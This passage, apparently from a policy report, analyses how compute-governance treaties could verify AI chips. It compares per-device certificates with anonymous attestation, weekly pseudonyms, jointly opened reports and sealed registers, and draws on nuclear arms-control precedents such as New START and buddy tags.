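A state that knew about the certificates could instead sign only one report with the stolen key and say that the other 199 chips had broken down. Some of 10,000 chips will probably be out of order in any week, so the claim isn't absurd. But the verifier knows which 199 chips didn't report, can see whether the same ones are missing every week, and can ask to inspect the broken hardware. Under full anonymity, a verifier that receives 9,801 reports each week can't tell whether the same chips are always missing or different ones are being repaired.

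### Why the revocation lists don't help at first

If the chips used EPID, the verifier could put a false report on the signature revocation list, but it would first have to know which report was false, and the 200 forgeries look exactly like the 9,800 honest reports. The film service got its evidence from a piracy tool that somebody had released. But a state may keep a secretly trained model on its own computers, and then the verifier would have no such evidence.

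Suppose an informant hands over one of the forged reports. The revocation manager adds its base and tag to the revocation list, and the following week the state can't use the stolen key to produce the required non-revocation proof. All 200 forgeries fail because the state signed them with the same key. The verifier now has 9,800 valid reports and knows that 200 chips are unaccounted for, but not which ones. The state can extract another key and restore the count a week later. The list also doesn't expose the forgeries from earlier weeks.

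The private-key revocation list is of even less use, because the state has no reason to reveal the secret it extracted.

Revocation is also a weaker sanction here than for the film service, which stops sending films to a pirate once the key is revoked. A chip with a revoked key can still train models, and the state suffers only if the verifier notices the missing reports and other governments act on them.

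### A state that extracts every key

Per-device identity fails if the state extracts enough keys. With keys from 50 of the 200 diverted chips, the state can make 9,850 chips appear to report, which leaves 150 to explain. With all 200 keys, it can send one clean report in the name of each diverted chip. The verifier then sees 10,000 identities once each, just as if the state had complied, and it would not detect the diversion under full anonymity either.

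Identifying the signing chip raises the number of keys a state would have to extract from one to 200. That is a serious obstacle if each extraction takes a laboratory several weeks or ruins the chip. It is a much smaller one if the state can reuse cheap equipment, as in the TEE.fail attack on server processors. Nobody is known to have extracted an NVIDIA GPU's identity key this way, but a treaty that lasted for years would have to allow for the possibility.

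Random inspections can still catch the state. The diverted chips make up 2% of the total, so if the verifier picks 114 serial numbers at random, there is a 90% chance that at least one belongs to a diverted chip. With 226, the chance is 99%. If one is picked, the state has to bring that chip back from the other building before the inspector arrives.

If the state has time to bring the chip back, the inspector has to rely on evidence from the chip itself. Its memory may still hold hashes from the forbidden run, unless the state disabled the recording. Shavit also argues that most hardware attacks cause damage that an inspector would almost certainly find. The 2025 attacks on server processors weaken this argument, because an attacker who attaches equipment to the server's memory connection may be able to remove the equipment later without marking the processor.

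### From a signature to a physical chip

A treaty verifier would want to know which chip signed a report so that it can inspect that chip if the report looks suspicious. Suppose one weekly report shows outdated firmware or an implausible amount of idle time. With per-device certificates, the verifier can look up the chip and send somebody to examine it. With anonymous reports, the verifier knows only that one of 10,000 chips needs examining, and finding it by random search would take about 5,000 inspections on average. Random inspections don't require identifiable signatures, because the register could list the chips' serial numbers and the verifier could choose from those even if the chips signed their reports anonymously.

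The film service could never have followed such a link, since it had no right to enter a customer's home and examine a laptop, so it could only refuse service. Treaty inspectors might have that right. Shavit cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which Russia allowed the United States to inspect its missiles at random.

Identifiable signatures also make it harder to fool an inspector on site. Suppose the state fills the 200 empty slots with dummy cases, prints the right serial numbers on them, and connects them all to a computer that holds the one stolen key. If the inspector requests anonymous signatures, all 200 cases will pass. If the signatures are identifiable and the register records which certificate belongs to which serial number, 199 will fail, because the stolen key matches only one serial number. The same check prevents a state from showing an inspector a set of chips in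 one city on Monday, then relabeling them and showing them again in another city on Thursday.

None of this works for a chip that was never registered. A state with an undeclared factory, or with old chips that nobody recorded, can train models on those chips without sending any reports, and no signature that the verifier expects will be missing. Shavit's scheme therefore starts tracking chips at the factory, and he suggests that inspectors also look for undeclared data centres by other means.

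## What would states gain from anonymous chips, and can pseudonyms meet both needs?

A verifier that can recognise every chip can do more than check whether a state is obeying the treaty. It can also map the state's computing week by week, including that of its armed forces and intelligence services. Anonymous reports would prevent a rival from building that map. Pseudonyms that change every week would hide most of it and still expose copied keys, but they would not show which chips had gone missing.

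### What identified reports reveal

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a central register of each chip's owner and location, updated at every sale, and estimates it could be ready in under a year. Suppose 600 chips in such a register stop reporting on a Friday and start again the next Wednesday at another address. A rival that can read the register would learn that the sites exchange equipment, how much the second received and how long the journey took.

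Sales records also reveal the supply route. If a chip sold to a trading company turns up in a military data centre, the rival learns that the company is a front. Officials who enforce export controls would like to know this, so the buyer has reason to hide it.

A saboteur could use a list of which chips are in each building to choose targets, and might not need to enter the building to attack them. A manufacturer working with a rival government could write harmful firmware and send it only to the 300 chips at an intelligence agency. If it didn't know which 300 they were, it would have to send the firmware to everyone, and somebody would be more likely to notice.

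The manufacturer matters to China because, where its data centres use American chips, a company in a rival state issues the attestation keys. DAA's enrolment method would help, because the issuer certifies a secret without seeing it, but the chip would have to choose that secret after delivery. If the key is burned in at the factory, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer to have destroyed every copy.

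Published proposals mostly keep a chip's computations private, but not its identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes add-on devices that check rules without exposing the owner's data, but its register lists every chip's owner and location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests unique identifiers that inspectors would check on site. Its precedent is the numbered, tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material.

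There is a good argument that states can accept this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He would focus on inspection methods that protect data and software.

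The comparison works well for the largest data centres, whose power lines and cooling plants satellites can photograph anyway, but less well for small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions one megawatt as a possible threshold for registering a data centre, which is roughly 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. A site of that size could fit into an ordinary building, and an intelligence service that had hidden one there would lose a secret if verification revealed it. Baker also expects states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security is a lower priority for them.

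### Numbered missiles

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, resembled a system of per-device identity. Every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. When a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, the notification forms, which the U.S. Government has published, required the owner to report the identifier, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date. The owner had to report most later changes within five days. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and read the identifiers for themselves.

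Under New START, the two sides still agreed not to publish identifiers or coordinates, and missiles on mobile launchers could leave their bases and go anywhere in the field. The United States reasoned that a missile the enemy can't find will survive a first strike, which makes a first strike less tempting. The treaty therefore assigned each mobile missile to a base but didn't require tracking it after it left. A chip treaty could similarly record which chips a state owns without tracking where each one is.

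Another difference from chips is that the inspected state made the numbers itself. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the earlier START treaty, defines an identifier as a production number that the inspected side applies to a missile "using its own technology". Such a number can't produce a digital signature, so an inspector has to travel to the missile to read it. But no rival can cancel it the way a chip's manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate.

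According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges in 2023, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, although both sides said they were still observing the limits.

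In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that they set no timetable and did not mention an agreement to reduce weapons. A certificate in every chip would not enable a treaty verifier to make a state admit inspectors, just as a number on every missile had not enabled the United States to make Russia admit them.

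### Counting without naming

Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, proposed a way to monitor a treaty that might limit more than 140,000 conventional weapons in 21 countries. Each side would get exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed it weapons. An inspector who found one untagged weapon would then have found a violation without counting the rest.

States wanted weapon tags that nobody could copy undetected and that would not help the other side locate the weapons in real time. Chips with their own certificates meet only the first requirement, and chips that sign on random bases meet only the second.

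A state may refuse to let a rival attach anything to a nuclear warhead. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, therefore revived an idea from the early 1990s, the "buddy tag", which stays near the warhead without touching it:

1. Each side receives one tag for every warhead it has declared. When it moves a warhead to another site, it sends a tag along, but any tag will do.
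2. Inspectors name a site at short notice. Traffic in and out of the site stops, and the host switches on the tags there.
3. A sensor in each tag detects whether anyone moves it by more than a metre, so the host can't bring in tags from elsewhere.
4. The inspectors count tags and warheads. If there are more warheads than tags, the host has broken the treaty.

The inspectors learn how many warheads are at one site on one day, but not which warheads they are or where they were last month. Somebody has to watch the perimeter until the inspectors arrive, a problem that DeLand and colleagues left to others. Critics also objected repeatedly that the host could display mock-ups and hide the real warheads elsewhere.

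Chips have an advantage over warheads here, because they can sign. Inspectors in a hall with 2,000 chips could pick a fresh basename, such as "inspection 14", and ask each chip for one signature. They should see 2,000 different tags. A dummy without a key can't sign, and dummies that share a stolen key all produce the same tag. If a second team uses the same basename at another site, no chip can be counted twice. None of the tags would match those in the weekly reports. This adaptation to chips is this report's inference, and it has a weakness. Unlike a buddy tag, which has to travel by road, a stolen key can cross a network in a second, so a state with 50 stolen keys could pass off 50 dummies as real chips.

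### A sealed declaration

Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, consider talks with North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea fears that if the talks collapsed, an attacker could use the list to find targets.

The proposed solution is a commitment, a short number that fixes a document's contents without revealing them. A grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, covers North Korea. For each point, North Korea writes down either the details of the site there or that there is none, adds a random number and hashes the result. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeats this with the results until only one number remains, and hands over that number.

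To reveal one site later, North Korea shows the entry for that point and the 18 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the final number. The United States repeats the calculation without seeing the other entries. If the result matches the final number, the entry was in the original declaration.

The United States can also name a place it finds suspicious, and North Korea must then open the entry for it. If North Korea declared a site there, inspectors visit later, and if it didn't, they make a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. A treaty would probably have to limit these requests, or the United States could ask about one place after another until it had the whole map.

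Glaser and Philippe had already proposed sealing warhead inventories in this way in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) add zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a state show that its warheads stay within a limit without revealing sensitive data about them. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a version without a treaty partner. A state seals a declaration about its missile silos, uses public random numbers to choose some of them, and shows through satellite imagery that the chosen silos are empty.

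### Four designs between the extremes

A chip treaty could combine these ideas with the methods of DAA and EPID in at least four ways:

| Design | Who can trace a report to a chip? | Who can revoke a key? | Could a rival revoke honest chips? | If the inspected state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pseudonyms | whoever holds the chip or its secret | the keeper of the signature list | yes, if it keeps the list alone | reports stop and the count falls |
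| Joint opening | both states together | both states, if they share the list | not without the other state | the report stays closed |
| Sealed register | inspectors, for chips whose rows the state opens | both states, if they share the list | not without the other state | the row stays closed |
| Issuer-based revocation after an inspection | nobody, from the issuer's records alone | the issuer | yes, if the issuer is on its side | inspectors find no evidence |

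Brickell and Li published issuer-based revocation for EPID, and the sealed register adapts the design by Philippe and colleagues. Basenames and split decryption keys are also established techniques. Applying these techniques to a chip treaty, including the rules about who controls what, is this report's own inference.

### One pseudonym per week

In the earlier example, a state declares 10,000 chips, diverts 200 of them, and uses one stolen key to sign all 200 missing reports. If every report must use the basename "week 12", the verifier receives 10,000 reports but only 9,801 different tags, one of which appears 200 times. The verifier then knows somebody has copied a key, and it can reject those 200 reports. It can't tell which chip the key came from, which 199 other chips sent no report, or where any of them are.

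If the state instead used the stolen key only once and blamed breakdowns for the gap, the verifier would see 9,801 tags in week 12 and 9,801 new ones in week 13, so it couldn't tell whether the same chips were missing both times.

If the basename changes only once a quarter, the verifier can settle this by counting the different tags that appear over 13 weeks. If chips break down and return after repair, the total rises towards 10,000. If it stays at 9,801, the same 199 chips have been silent throughout. However, the verifier can also see 600 tags stop appearing in the same week, which suggests a move between sites, although it doesn't show which sites.

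The verifier could also ask to see the broken chips. Inspectors would compare their serial numbers with the register and, if a chip still runs, have it sign under "week 12". If the resulting tag appears in that week's reports, either the chip was working or somebody else has its key. A state could hand over burnt-out dummies that can't sign, so the inspectors would also have to examine the silicon.

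Inspectors with a chip on their bench can also identify its past reports, because its tag under a given basename never changes. If "week 12" hashes to 4, a chip with the secret 7 sends the tag 8 that week, and it will produce 8 again if inspectors ask it to sign under "week 12" a year later. They can then find the report it sent and compare it with the evidence in the chip's memory, without anyone needing a master key. The same property would let a rival trace chips from a distance, so the computer around the chip should refuse every basename except the current one unless an inspection is under way.

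Pseudonyms rely heavily on the issuer's honesty, because the verifier counts certified secrets instead of chips. A manufacturer that sided with the inspected state could certify 200 extra secrets and load them onto an ordinary computer, bringing the count back to 10,000. It could also issue false per-device certificates, but each would have to name a registered chip, which an inspector could ask to see. With pseudonyms, the verifier would have to supervise enrolment to make sure each chip gets only one secret.

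### Opening with two keys

If a report looks suspicious, the verifier will want to know which chip sent it. A treaty could restore the opening key that DAA and EPID left out, and split it between the two states.

Each chip leaves a tag with the issuer when it enrols. For the chip with the secret 7, this tag is 13 in the small group modulo 23. The chip encrypts the 13 and attaches the result to every report, with a zero-knowledge proof that it has encrypted its own tag and nobody else's. Let the inspecting state hold the secret number 3 and the inspected state the secret number 5. Opening a report then works like this:

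1. The two states publish a joint encryption key, 2³⁺⁵ = 3.
2. The chip picks a random number, say 2, and attaches 2² = 4 and 13 × 3² = 2 to its report.
3. To open the report, the inspecting state computes 4³ = 18 and the inspected state computes 4⁵ = 12.
4. They multiply these numbers to get 9. Dividing 2 by 9 gives 13, the chip's enrolment tag.

In a group of realistic size, neither state can find the tag alone. This protects the inspected state from secret tracing, but it also lets that state withhold its half, which it will want to do when the report would prove that it cheated. A third party could hold another share, so that any two of the three shares would open a report. The inspected state could then not block an opening by itself, but its rival and the third party could open every report without its knowledge.

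Opening also does little to find chips that send no reports. In the example, it would identify the chip behind the copied key, but the other 199 have sent no reports to open. The two states could open all the remaining reports and find the missing chips by elimination, but this would destroy the anonymity of the 9,800 honest chips. In principle, they could reveal only the 199 identities by using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

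### A register that opens one row at a time

A sealed register starts from the chips instead of the reports. The state lists all 10,000 chips, each with its serial number, enrolment tag, building and a random number, and gives the verifier only the final hash. To open one row, the state also sends 14 more hashes, or 448 bytes. Without the random numbers, a rival that knew the serial numbers and tags and suspected 50 buildings could hash all 500,000 combinations and read the whole register.

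The verifier picks rows by a public random draw, so neither side can steer the choice. As in the earlier calculation, drawing 114 rows gives a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 200 diverted chips. The state opens the chosen rows, and inspectors go to the buildings listed in them. If the state seals a new register every week, it can move chips without telling anyone, but it can't later change its account of where they were.

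Random draws also gradually reveal the buildings, so a sealed register can hide a small site for a while but can barely hide a large one. A building that houses 1,000 of the 10,000 chips will almost certainly appear in a draw of 114 rows. A building with 100 chips has a 68% chance of appearing in one draw and a 90% chance of appearing at least once in two.

The state could keep its buildings secret by bringing the chosen chips to a neutral site, as Shavit allows. But this would give it time to fetch a diverted chip from wherever it was, and a motion sensor like the buddy tag's could not reveal the diversion, because every chosen chip has to travel.

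A state may also have an honest reason to refuse to open a row, such as the chip being in an intelligence agency. But if the treaty let it exempt even 2% of its chips, it could exempt all 200 that it had diverted. A better treaty would treat every closed row as a breach and let the state present sensitive chips at a neutral site.

Sealing the register doesn't help inspectors find chips that the state never declared. Baker reports that nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To help inspectors find undeclared chips, the state could seal a second register arranged by place, as in the North Korean design, and answer questions about buildings that foreign intelligence agencies found suspicious.

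### Who keeps the revocation list?

Inspectors may find a chip someone has cut open. Its key could already be on any computer in the country, so they want to revoke the key, but they have neither its secret nor a report they can attribute to the chip. Issuer-based revocation suits this case because the issuer only has to list the chip's enrolment tag. After that, nobody signing with the key can produce the non-revocation proof.

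But a manufacturer under a rival's influence might add 500 honest chips that nobody had inspected to the revocation list. Those chips could no longer prove that they weren't on the list, so 500 reports would be missing the next week, and the rival could accuse the state of diverting the chips. The state could clear itself by producing them, but that would reveal to its rival 500 chips that it had a right to keep anonymous.

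A rival that controlled the signature revocation list could do the same with genuine reports. It could also learn where each report came from by listing them one at a time and watching which site's count fell by one. Ordinary certificates don't protect against a hostile issuer either, since the manufacturer can revoke them on its own.

A treaty could instead require both states to sign every entry, with the inspection record attached, and have the chips ignore any entry without both signatures. The inspected state could then veto entries, so a third party would have to settle disputes, as with joint opening.

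With weekly pseudonyms, inspectors could often do without a revocation list. They could impound the opened chip, if it still works, and have it sign under each week's basename. If "week 13" hashes to 3, the chip with the secret 7 produces the tag 2. If a report from that week carries the same tag, somebody is using a copy of the chip's key, and the verifier can reject it. This method gives a rival no power over chips it doesn't hold, but it requires the inspected state to surrender the opened chip, and it fails if the attack destroyed the chip.

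### What gives the signer away regardless

All these designs hide a chip only among the others in its group. If the manufacturer puts each generation of chips into a separate group, and a state owns 40 of the newest, a signature from that group narrows the search to those 40. A rare firmware version or an exact operation count in a report may also be enough to recognise a chip from one week to the next, so reports should contain only coarse figures.

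A group with every AI chip in the world would hide each chip better, but it would let a state borrow reports from an ally's chips to fill gaps in its own. If all states used the same weekly basename, a borrowed chip would produce the same tag in two countries' reports, but the verifier would have to compare reports across countries to notice.

Network addresses are harder to deal with. A data centre that sends 1,000 reports from its own address reveals its size and probably its location, even if the signatures are anonymous. The state could collect all reports at one gateway and forward them in random order. Dropping any would lower the count, so this arrangement poses little risk to the verifier.

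A gateway would rule out location checks by signal delay, though, because those checks require the chip to answer the verifier's server directly. If the verifier repeats such a check from servers all over the country and counts the different tags near each one, it can map where the chips are, which anonymity was supposed to prevent. A state that accepts these checks for all its chips gives up most of the secrecy that pseudonyms could offer.
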